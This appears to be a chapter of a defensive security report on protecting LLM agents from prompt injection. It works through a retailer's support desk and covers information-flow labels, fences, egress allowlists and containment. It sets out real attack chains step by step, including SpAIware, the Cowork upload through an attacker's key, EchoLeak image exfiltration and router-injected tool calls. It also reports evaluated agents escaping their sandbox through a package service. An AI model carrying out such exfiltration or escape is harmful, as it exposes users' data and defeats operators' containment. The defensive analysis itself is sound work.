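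As in the dual-LLM pattern, the planner can also see an isolated model's answer if that answer comes from a fixed set, such as yes or no to whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no in a consequential decision but reject untrusted free text.

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo. The table leaves out attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful and averages task completion over the benchmark's four environments.

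| Agent | Policies enforced | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | yes | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | no | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | yes | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful, and the variables recovered part of that loss. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. However, Costa and colleagues used knowledge of the attacks to label the data, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A retailer doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write, so it would have to either distrust more fields and complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a field that an attacker uses.

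FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one place to another, but an observer can still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Suppose a program sends an outsider the number 1 if a private note mentions fraud and 0 otherwise. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the check, yet the outsider learns whether the note mentions fraud. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require noninterference, which they consider too restrictive for a useful agent.

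### Why noninterference is too strict

Noninterference requires that if two runs of a system differ only in their secrets, an observer sees the same thing in both. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, by Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey, explains why this requirement rules out useful agents.

Suppose Alice tells her agent to send her availability to anyone who emails a meeting request. The reply depends on her calendar, so the agent violates noninterference even though it does what she asked. Alice could write a policy that permits this disclosure, but she would need a new policy for every task. Such a policy also lists what the agent may disclose but doesn't show what an injection adds.

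Whether an agent is insecure depends on what the attacker gains when its model obeys an injected instruction. If an attacker writes "send your calendar" and the agent obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. But an injection that makes the agent send a password-reset code it also holds gives the attacker something new.

### Comparison with a reference agent

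Dongol separates the two cases by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner writes before either agent reads any untrusted content, and both run under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content.

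For any run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets it reads, Act(r) the attacker's inputs and Obs(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs with different secrets σ₁ and σ₂ leak if the attacker does the same thing in both and sees different results:

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of runs, the reference agent also has two runs that leak the same pair of secrets. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but the attacker's email may differ. The injected instruction "send your calendar" is therefore acceptable, because an honest meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same calendar. No email makes the reference agent reveal the reset code, so sending the code counts as a leak.

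Relative security comes from research on processors that execute instructions speculatively, before it is certain they are needed. This can expose data that the program itself would never reveal. The real agent corresponds to a speculative processor, and the reference agent corresponds to one that executes instructions in order.

Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose the support desk tells callers whether the PIN they gave is correct, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. Even without the injection, an attacker could distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so relative security allows the leak. Yet a normal reply only confirms or rules out one guess. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects the leak because the reference agent's inputs can't depend on the secrets.

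### What the fence theorem states and assumes

A fence is a rule in the monitor that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Suppose an agent has already read Alice's account number when she asks it to summarize an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number attached, which would send the number to the attacker's server. With a fence, the monitor revokes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email and refuses the injected call.

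By Dongol's fence theorem, the agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never grants any of them back. This holds for every plan, whichever texts the model treats as instructions. Whenever the model follows an injection, the monitor blocks the call and the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same for both agents. The argument also establishes uniform relative security, which rules out leaks like the one involving the PIN.

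The theorem makes several assumptions about the attack. Each injected instruction asks for one tool call. The call can include any secret in the agent's memory, but when the model obeys an instruction can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies. The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing. If the agent runs indefinitely, the theorem also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

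The system around the model must meet further conditions:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, and content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

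Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, helped generate the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. An error is therefore more likely to be a mismatch between the definitions and a real system than a flaw in the logic.

Dongol also models the attack through GitHub's server. Revoking the pull-request tool when the agent reads its first issue stops the leak. But the user had asked the agent to deal with the open issues, which might require a pull request, and revoking the tool would block that pull request too.

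### Early, middle and late fences

A plan can also raise the fence itself, by calling a lock that revokes the sending tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock in a plan that reads an email and a secret:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Early | lock, read email, read secret | nothing |
| Middle | read email, lock, read secret | data already in memory |
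| Late | read email, read secret, lock | data already in memory and the secret |

If an agent reads an untrusted email and loses permission to send data only when it is about to read private data, it can still leak data in between. It may have private data left from an earlier task, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email. Waiting to withdraw permission until just before the plan's own risky step wouldn't help either, because an injection can add its own call at any point after the email is read.

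The monitor can also restore tools too early. Suppose an agent handles emails in a loop, and the monitor restores its sending tool whenever the user makes a new request. If the first email is still in the context, the model can then use the tool to follow instructions in that email. Starting a new session for each email avoids this, because the monitor restores the tool only once the context is empty.

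An empty context isn't enough protection if the attacker's text is stored elsewhere. In an attack called SpAIware, a document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory, and later conversations loaded that memory automatically. Dongol proposes treating a memory load as another untrusted read, so that it also revokes access to the tools.

The restrictions must also cover tools from servers other than the one that supplied the untrusted text. A malicious tool server can write a tool description that tells the agent to misuse a trusted server's email tool. Revoking only the malicious server's tools would leave the email tool available for this attack.

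### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets an agent that has read untrusted content use a tool. In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval covers the tool, it permits the next message whatever its content. An injection can make the model send out Alice's private data after she approves the reply but before the agent sends it. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she approved.

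If Alice approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks any other message. An injected copy of the approved reply can still go out early, but the attacker receives the same message as before. Exact approval is therefore relatively secure against an attacker who sees only messages, provided the model doesn't obey injections forever.

An attacker who can time the agent's steps may learn slightly more. The attacker injects an instruction to send the private data immediately. If the data matches the approved reply, the message arrives one step early. If not, the monitor blocks it and the reply arrives on schedule. The attacker can tell from the timing whether the two match. This hardly matters for a long reply, but it could reveal a secret with only a few possible values, such as "approved" or "declined".

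The support desk faces the same choice with refunds. If an employee approves "one refund", an injection can cause the desk to use that approval for the €95 kettle instead of the coffee grinder. If the employee approves €79 for the duplicate grinder payment, the refund tool can reject everything else. This protection depends on the employee noticing any wrong details.

A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness as approving a tool. If the limit is one message, an injection can use it up before the planned message is sent. Dongol's safe version sends the one allowed message before reading the email, which works only if that message doesn't depend on the email's contents.

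### Harm that relative security does not detect

Relative security covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out harmful actions that leak nothing. Suppose an injection makes the executor pay the attacker €100, whatever the agent's secrets are. The payment reveals nothing about those secrets, so it doesn't violate relative security. A fence that revokes the refund tool would still block the payment, but another monitor could allow it and count as secure.

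A monitor that denies every call also counts as secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent can do anything, and the comparison shows no difference. Dongol therefore says developers must check separately whether the agent can complete its tasks.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can break security when combined. The email summariser is secure with only the inbox tool or only the fetch tool, but it leaks with both. Removing a permission can also change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends the attacker a secret, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the same secret. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the operator revokes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injected fetch now counts as a leak, even though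 the agent reveals nothing new. An operator who relies on such a verdict has to check it again after every change in permissions, including reductions.

### A router or packager that feeds an executor

The theory excludes systems of several agents, so it proves nothing about the support desk as a whole. But its examples suggest a problem if the retailer treats the three models as one agent. The first untrusted read would then happen when the router opens the email. A fence at that point would revoke the refund tool before the packager starts work, so the desk could never pay a refund.

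If the retailer restricts each model separately, the router has no tools to withdraw and the packager has only its lookup tool. The packager doesn't need that tool either if ordinary code looks up the sender first.

The executor is harder to protect because it starts a new session with the refund tool available. If its monitor treats the work order as trusted, it never withdraws the tool, and the attacker's text gets through much as it did through ChatGPT's memory. If the monitor treats the whole order as untrusted, the executor loses the refund tool before it can do its job.

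The retailer can avoid this choice by treating the fields differently. Dongol shows that an agent is relatively secure under any monitor if a trusted program first rewrites untrusted content so that the model never takes it for an instruction. An interface can do this by passing only values in a fixed format. The router's queue name is such a value, and so are the work order's action type, customer number and amount once code has checked them. A compromised packager could still choose a wrong value, but it couldn't put a sentence into any of these fields.

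The free-text description has no such protection, so the executor should act before reading it. The work could run in this order:

1. The executor reads the three checked fields and issues the refund.
2. The monitor revokes the refund and database tools.
3. The executor reads the description and writes a note for the case file.

An injection in the description can't change a payment made before the executor reads the description. If the executor needs the description to decide on a refund, an employee can approve the exact payment instead.

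A fence still wouldn't stop the executor from sending bad data in a call it was always going to make. In one of Dongol's examples, an injection makes no calls but overwrites a variable with a secret, and the plan later sends that variable to the attacker. The support desk has the same weakness if its receipts quote the description. A packager that can look up other customers could write someone else's number in the description, and the executor would send it using a tool it needs for its normal work.

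FIDES's policy on recipients could block that receipt, because the customer isn't allowed to read the other person's number. But the number's label has to travel with it from the packager's program to the executor's, and a work order saved as plain text would lose the label, so the queue has to store a label with each field. Ordinary code outside the packager has to assign these labels, since an attacker who controls the packager's program could mark anything as trusted.

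## Network allowlists enforced outside the model

An egress allowlist specifies the only network destinations a component may contact, and software outside the model enforces it. Removing the model's tools doesn't provide the same protection, because an attacker who controls the packager's whole program can use it to open network connections directly. Without an allowlist, the attacker could send customer data to any server on the internet.

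### One outbound request

Suppose the packager uses a hosted language model at `api.model-provider.example`. The retailer runs the packager in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, whose only network connection leads to an egress proxy. This can be the same proxy that attaches credentials. A request then goes through five steps:

1. The packager's program asks the proxy to connect it to `api.model-provider.example` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
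2. The proxy identifies the component by the connection on which the request arrived, not by anything the program claims about itself, and opens that component's list.
3. The proxy looks for an exact match of name and port. If it finds none, it refuses the request and logs it.
4. If it finds a match, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. It rejects an address inside the retailer's own network, because a public name has no reason to lead there.
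5. The proxy connects to the address and relays the traffic.

Many programs can be configured to use a proxy, but this setting doesn't enforce anything, because malicious code can ignore it and try to connect directly. That attempt fails only if the environment has no route out except the proxy.

The proxy looks up the domain name itself because a lookup can leak data. On an ordinary computer, a program sends the name to a resolver, which forwards the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data that a program writes into the name, even if a firewall blocks every later connection. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* documents such a leak in Anthropic's coding assistant (CVE-2025-55284).

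NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This isn't quite enough, because even a trusted resolver forwards queries to the domain owner's server unless it also refuses unlisted names. In the design above, the packager has no resolver, and the proxy looks up only names it has already approved.

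### Filtering by address, name or content

The simplest filter is a firewall rule that compares the IP address and port with a list. It works for any traffic, encrypted or not. However, hosting companies change their addresses from time to time and often serve many customers' websites from the same ones, so a rule that allows the model provider may also allow unrelated sites.

A filter can check the domain name instead of the IP address, which lets it distinguish two sites that share an address. It reads the name from the request to the proxy or from the opening message of an encrypted connection, where the name is usually unencrypted. But the sender chooses this name, and some hosting services have delivered requests to a different site that the sender named inside the encrypted traffic. The filter also can't see which account a request uses or what data it contains.

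The proxy has to decrypt the packager's requests to read them. The packager's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which then opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. The retailer must first install the proxy's certificate in the packager's environment so that the packager accepts the proxy in place of the provider's server.

| Filter | What it sees when the packager calls its model | What it can't tell apart |
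|---|---|---|
| Address and port | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | the provider and another site at the same address |
| Domain name | `api.model-provider.example` | the retailer's account and an attacker's account |
| Decrypted content | the operation, the account key and the text | ordinary text and text with a well-disguised secret |

A decrypting proxy can let text through to the model but block file uploads to the same provider. It can also read every customer's email and every key that passes through it, so a break-in there is serious. Programs that accept only the real server's certificate stop working behind it.

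Checking fixed parts of a request, such as the operation and the account, is more reliable than searching for suspicious text. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says inspection is useful for visibility, but he wouldn't rely on it to catch injected instructions because an attacker needs only one variant that the filter misses.

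### Where to keep the rule

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the prompt as routine task instructions whose setup steps included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

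The figure comes from a single prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate. But little marked the instruction as suspicious, since it came from the model's own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, namely a network block that applies whatever the model tries to do and a file system that keeps the credentials out of its reach.

A rule in the packager's prompt would have the same weakness. A rule in the program that carries out the model's tool calls is stronger, but NVIDIA points out that such a program can inspect a command only before it starts. If the command then launches another program, the check doesn't cover it. Operating system controls cover every process in the isolated environment, however it started.

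The allowlist also has to be somewhere the component can't write. NVIDIA says agents should never be able to modify their own configuration files, even with a user's approval, because those files often list what the agent may do. An attacker may not need to persuade the model. Three of the flaws that outsiders reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, the code came from a settings file inside a downloaded project, and Claude Code read that file as it started.

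Malicious code inside a virtual machine might gain full control of the machine's operating system, which limits how much isolation inside the machine can protect. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and says two would still work after such a takeover because they run outside that operating system.

The support desk's list should therefore be stored on the proxy or the host machine, under an account that none of the three components can use. Anything that can change the list also belongs on the reach graph. If the proxy loads its list each night from a shared code repository, anyone who can write to that repository can give the packager a route to the internet.

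### The shortest list for each role

| Component | With a hosted model | With a model inside its own environment |
|---|---|---|
| Router | model endpoint, internal queue | nothing |
| Packager | model endpoint, internal queue | nothing |
| Executor | model endpoint, internal queue, refund service, customer database | internal queue, refund service, customer database |

The router can run without network access if ordinary code outside its environment writes one email to a file, starts the router, and reads back one line. If that line is one of the eight queue names, the code moves the email to that queue. The packager can work the same way and return a work order, as long as the outside code looks up the customer number first. An attacker who takes over either program can then influence its output but can't contact anyone directly.

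Developers might add several unnecessary entries to the allowlist out of habit. Neither component needs access to a mail server, because the mail system delivers the email. Neither needs a package registry if the retailer installs all the software when it builds the environment. They don't need a logging service either, since an outside program can collect their logs. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Cowork, whose administrators retrieve event logs from the virtual machine afterward.

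The hosted version is still risky with only two allowed destinations, because some model providers also offer web search and fetch the pages from their own servers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its network controls entirely, and that users can easily overlook this even though Anthropic documents it. If the packager's program could turn on such a feature, it could reach outside sites through the provider. The retailer can disable these features for its account, or have a decrypting proxy reject any request that uses them.

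A local model avoids this problem, but one small enough to run on the retailer's own hardware may be easier to mislead, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was in the compliance-document tests. That risk is probably more acceptable for the router, which can only choose a queue, than for the packager.

### Data leaving through a listed service

Claude Cowork allowed outbound traffic only to a list of domains, partly to stop injected instructions from sending users' files to an attacker. The list included Anthropic's `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without it. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) reported in January that the security company Prompt Armor had found a way around the list.

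The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic account key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the attacker could retrieve the files from their own account.

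Researchers demonstrated this attack, and the accounts of it mention no real victims. Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red had already shown that Claude's file storage could leak data this way. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* explains that the default network setting, "Package managers only", also permitted Anthropic's API. Someone who read only that name would have had no reason to expect an upload service on the allowlist. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that network access was on by default for certain plans.

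Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its own servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's, but code with full control of the machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

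Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function a component can reach through the listed domain. On that view, the packager's entry for its model provider grants far more than the packager uses. The retailer can narrow the grant by having the proxy allow only requests that use the retailer's own key to send text to the model.

A component can also leak data without uploading a file, by putting the data in the address of an ordinary web page request. Anyone who can read the site's visitor logs can then recover it. Thakker doesn't think network controls solve this problem. He warns that approving a host means trusting the platform, not everything people can write on it, and he prefers a boundary with a person approving any exception.

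He finds that most lists fail unnoticed at package installation, because developers add the public registries, where strangers can publish. He recommends an internal repository of reviewed packages, which he says closes most of the gap. But every listed component can contact the repository, and its software may have flaws. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a security evaluation reached the public internet through the internal package service their isolated environment allowed them to use, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

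Some listed services also forward requests by design. A translation site may fetch any page a user names, and a chat service may fetch a link to build a preview. If the packager can reach such a service, it can indirectly reach whatever the service will contact, so even a short allowlist can permit access to many destinations. The designer should draw an arrow on the reach graph from each listed service to everything that service can fetch or write to.

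### Leaks through the reader's device

A packager with no network access can still cause a network request if its output contains a link or an image. The request comes from the reader's computer, so the packager's allowlist doesn't cover it. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that the boundary around an agent has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on its output. His company sells agent security, but the EchoLeak attack supports his argument.

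EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how one email could extract confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's injection detector doesn't flag it.
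2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, obeys the instructions, and writes an answer with an image whose web address contains confidential information.
3. Microsoft's filter removes outside links in the usual format but misses the format used here.
4. The employee's program displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image, which sends the information out as part of the address.

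The last step should have failed because Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load content from. SC Media explains that the policy allowed images only from a set of domains related to Microsoft services. One of those domains belonged to Microsoft Teams and fetched images from outside addresses on request. The image address pointed to that Teams service, so the browser allowed the request, and the service then contacted the attacker's server.

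Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the neglected format from incoming external content. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

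Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was new because it needed no click, but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of link-based leaks researchers had already seen in a dozen products. Cleaning the incoming email doesn't determine what a model will write, so a designer still has to control how programs display the answer.

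At the support desk, an employee may review the work order's description on a web page. A compromised packager could write an image URL that contains the customer's home address, and the employee's browser would try to load it. The case page can prevent this by showing the description as plain text, without images or clickable links. If the desk also posts work orders to a staff chat, the retailer should turn off link previews there, or the chat service may fetch the URL before anybody reads the message.

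A content security policy on the case page adds a second barrier, as long as none of the allowed sites forwards requests. Limiting the amount of outgoing text is less useful, because a short link can give access to a large file. Willison (2026) described a Microsoft case in which a prompt injection could leak pre-authorised OneDrive download links, which an attacker could use to fetch the files directly.

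### Current guidance

NVIDIA's security team treats network controls as mandatory for coding agents. It recommends narrow allowlists, a person's approval for any connection outside them, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that users can't override. Each approval should cover only one connection. Thakker starts with no network access, then adds host names without wildcards.

Governments have published broader advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls for isolation and for constraints that agents cannot override. It lists network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that should wait for a person's review or approval, but it doesn't set out an egress allowlist.

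The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the co-authors, gave more specific advice in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency advises using allowlists and denying connectivity by default where possible. According to DIGIT, the agency says agents should always run in sandboxes that control their local and network access. For particularly risky activities, it considers an isolated and disconnected environment the most robust choice.

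These sources agree that limits should be enforced outside the model, but they differ on how often to ask a person for permission. Anthropic's usage data suggests that asking often doesn't work well. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Requests fell by 84% when Anthropic introduced a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent write freely in its own workspace. With fewer requests, a person has more time to consider each one, although Anthropic doesn't report whether users' decisions improved.

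Asking a person to approve unlisted addresses isn't worthwhile for the support desk's router and packager, which process emails all day with nobody watching and have no legitimate reason to contact such addresses. The proxy can refuse the connection and raise an alarm. A coding agent that installs new packages every hour would set off this alarm constantly, but a single refused connection from a router is good evidence of a fault or a break-in.

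### Upkeep and broken tasks

NVIDIA acknowledges that a universal allowlist is hard to define because agents do such varied work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent more access than its operator intended. If a supplier abandons a domain and the retailer leaves it on the list, a stranger could register the domain and receive whatever the component sends there.

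An allowlist can also break a working system. If the model provider moves its service to a new host name, the proxy blocks the new name, the router can't reach its model, and ordinary code puts every email in the general queue until someone updates the list. That failure is safe but tedious, so an administrator may use a wildcard to allow every host name under the provider's domain. If the provider also hosts customers' projects under that domain, the wildcard lets the component contact an attacker's project.

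The retailer can reduce the disruption by logging connections for a week before refusing any. It shouldn't approve everything in the log, because the log could include traffic from a component that was already compromised. Each allowlist entry needs a stated purpose and an employee who removes it when that purpose ends. Thakker recommends automated tests that try to reach an unlisted host every time someone adds a tool or connector, because these additions change an agent's exposure.

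Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies that considered Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Exported event logs help with later investigation, but Anthropic accepts that they don't replace live monitoring.

Some tasks need to reach destinations that nobody can list in advance. A customer might send a link to a photo of her broken coffee grinder instead of attaching the photo. A packager without network access can't open the link, and allowing popular photo sites would also let a compromised packager send data to them. The retailer could ask customers for attachments, but that would take an extra email and cause some annoyance.

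The retailer could also have a separate fetcher open the link in a customer's email. The fetcher could reach the public web but would hold no customer data and couldn't reach the retailer's internal network. Thakker similarly accepts fairly broad web access for an agent that can't see anything internal. Ordinary code would copy the link from the email and pass it to the fetcher before the packager starts work. If the packager supplied the link instead, it could write a customer's details into the address, and the fetcher would send them to an outside site.

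## Harm through output the component is allowed to produce

Fences, separate accounts and network allowlists restrict what a compromised component can do itself, but not what others do after reading its output. A component with no tools can still have effects through the permissions of whoever acts on what it writes. For example, the support desk's packager can't issue refunds, but the executor issues the refunds described in the packager's work orders.

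### A valid work order for the wrong customer

Matching the customer number to the sender's account doesn't work when customers write from an address the shop doesn't know. Suppose the retailer therefore lets the packager work out the customer number from details in the email. A customer writes from her office about the coffee grinder that the shop charged her for twice. An attacker controls the packager's program, which writes this work order:

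- Customer number: 48213
- Action type: refund
- Amount: €79.00
- Description: Charged twice for one order, refund the duplicate payment.

Account 48213 belongs to the attacker, who bought the same grinder last week and kept it. Ordinary code accepts the work order because the account exists, "refund" is an allowed action, the amount is below €100, and it matches a payment on that account. The executor sends €79 to the attacker's card.

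The packager has broken no rule. It wrote only to its permitted queue and contacted no forbidden address, and the payment service logged an ordinary refund by the executor. Even with the €100 cap, up to €40,000 a day could go to the wrong people at 400 refunds a day, though the attacker profits only from refunds to accounts he controls.

The packager has no permissions left that matter here, so removing more wouldn't help. The retailer can make the executor check more, or arrange the work so that a packager's output can harm only the person whose email it read. An old argument about mail software supports the second approach.

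### Bernstein's case against minimising privilege

Daniel J. Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that delivers email between internet servers, because he was tired of security holes in its main rival, Sendmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later he wrote that nobody had found one, and he doubled the offer.

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that restricting a program may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes the holes. He wanted programmers to instead reduce the amount of trusted code, which is code whose bugs could violate the user's security requirements. Code is untrusted only if it can't violate those requirements, whatever it does.

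Bernstein's example was a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the numerical address for a website's name. In 1996, researchers published a way to keep this helper from reading the computer's disk. A bug later turned up in the lookup library. An attacker could use it to take over the helper, falsify every address the browser received from then on, and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein argued that programmers had to fix such bugs whether or not the helper was confined.

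The example is sound, because the helper's job was to tell the browser where to connect, and it could send someone to a fake bank without access to the disk. The confinement was still useful, since an attacker who took over the helper could no longer read the user's files through it. The damage also depended on the browser, which checks a website's certificate on an encrypted connection, so a false address normally leads to a warning. A check by the recipient can therefore prevent a harm that remains possible when only the sender is restricted.

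Bernstein preferred to make the helper's bugs harmless. He described code that extracts an address from an email's header, a part of Sendmail in which a researcher found a serious hole in 2003. If the code can read only that one email and print only one string, an attacker who takes it over can choose the string, but he could already do that by writing the email.

A router that starts afresh for each email and returns only a queue name comes close to this standard. A sender who takes it over controls where his own email goes, which he could mostly have done by choosing his words. The standard fails when the email contains somebody else's text, as with the dishonest seller who misroutes complaints. It also fails for the packager, because a customer is entitled to ask for a refund but not to decide whether to get one. Bernstein acknowledged that his argument assumes the sender is entitled to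 control the output.

He also warned against letting one program handle data from several sources. In a list of email subjects, each sender should control only one line. Suppose the retailer's packager also writes a daily list of complaints. If one run of the model reads 200 emails and writes the whole list, a single injected email can delete or change the other 199 entries. The retailer can prevent this by running the model separately on each email and joining the results with ordinary code, so that each email can affect only its own entry.

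### What containment still achieves

Bernstein once praised qmail's separation of privileges. The qmail documentation stated that an intruder who controlled five of its programs still couldn't take over the computer. He later pointed out that an intruder who took over one of them, the program that sends mail to other servers, could steal and corrupt all outgoing mail. He credited qmail's security record to its small number of bugs, not to its privilege separation.

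That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objected that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored Postfix, Exim and Courier. Bernstein himself also made the claim that qmail had no holes, and he didn't count an overflow that Georgi Guninski had pointed out, because the memory limits in a standard configuration kept it from doing harm. If Bernstein was right, qmail's separation had nothing to contain in those ten years, so the record can't show how well containment works. OpenSSH gives a better test, because its developers could check their design against known flaws.

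*Qmail retrospective* (2025) accepts that programmers must fix a security hole whether or not its damage is contained, but it defends containment. An attacker who crashes a shop's website does much less harm than one who steals customers' names, addresses and card details.

Containment matters more for language models than it did for qmail, because Bernstein's first remedy was to write code with fewer bugs, and nobody knows how to eliminate a model's vulnerability to injected text. Isolating the packager prevents an attacker from using it to reach the customer database or the internet. It does not prevent wrongful refunds, so the packager is still trusted code, in Bernstein's sense, where refunds are concerned.

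### Testing 428 API routers

The best field evidence on borrowed permissions comes from API routers. A router can't run anything on a developer's computer, but a coding agent will carry out the tool calls in the answers the router passes to it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so a tool call has the developer's authority. Anyone who can alter an answer before it reaches the agent can therefore act with that authority.

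In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They bought access to 28 API routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes how they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. They also let monitored credentials pass through, so that any later use would reveal a theft.

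| Behaviour | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted an injection only if the API router rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The wallet held less than $50.

Two of the nine API routers that injected code hid it. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent ran commands without asking its user and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either with a few requests would have found nothing wrong, and the researchers may have missed others with triggers their tests didn't set off.

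About 2% of the API routers tested injected code. This figure covers only part of the market, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and the study left out services for large companies.

An honest operator can also end up passing traffic to a dishonest one, because resellers buy access from other resellers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers built them into working services. The decoys carried about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the relay could have run commands on the users' machines. The users could not see that their traffic passed through the decoys.

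A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 API routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It found no confirmed injection in 3,332 answers to requests about code and software setup. However, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, sent separate requests without credentials, and never ran the returned tool calls. Their tests would have missed an API router that misbehaves only during long automated sessions. The tool calls returned when tools were disabled may have had an innocent cause, and Wu and colleagues don't accuse anyone. Still, an API router may return a tool call even when a program specifies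 "no tools", so the program has to refuse the call itself.

### Injected calls in four coding agents

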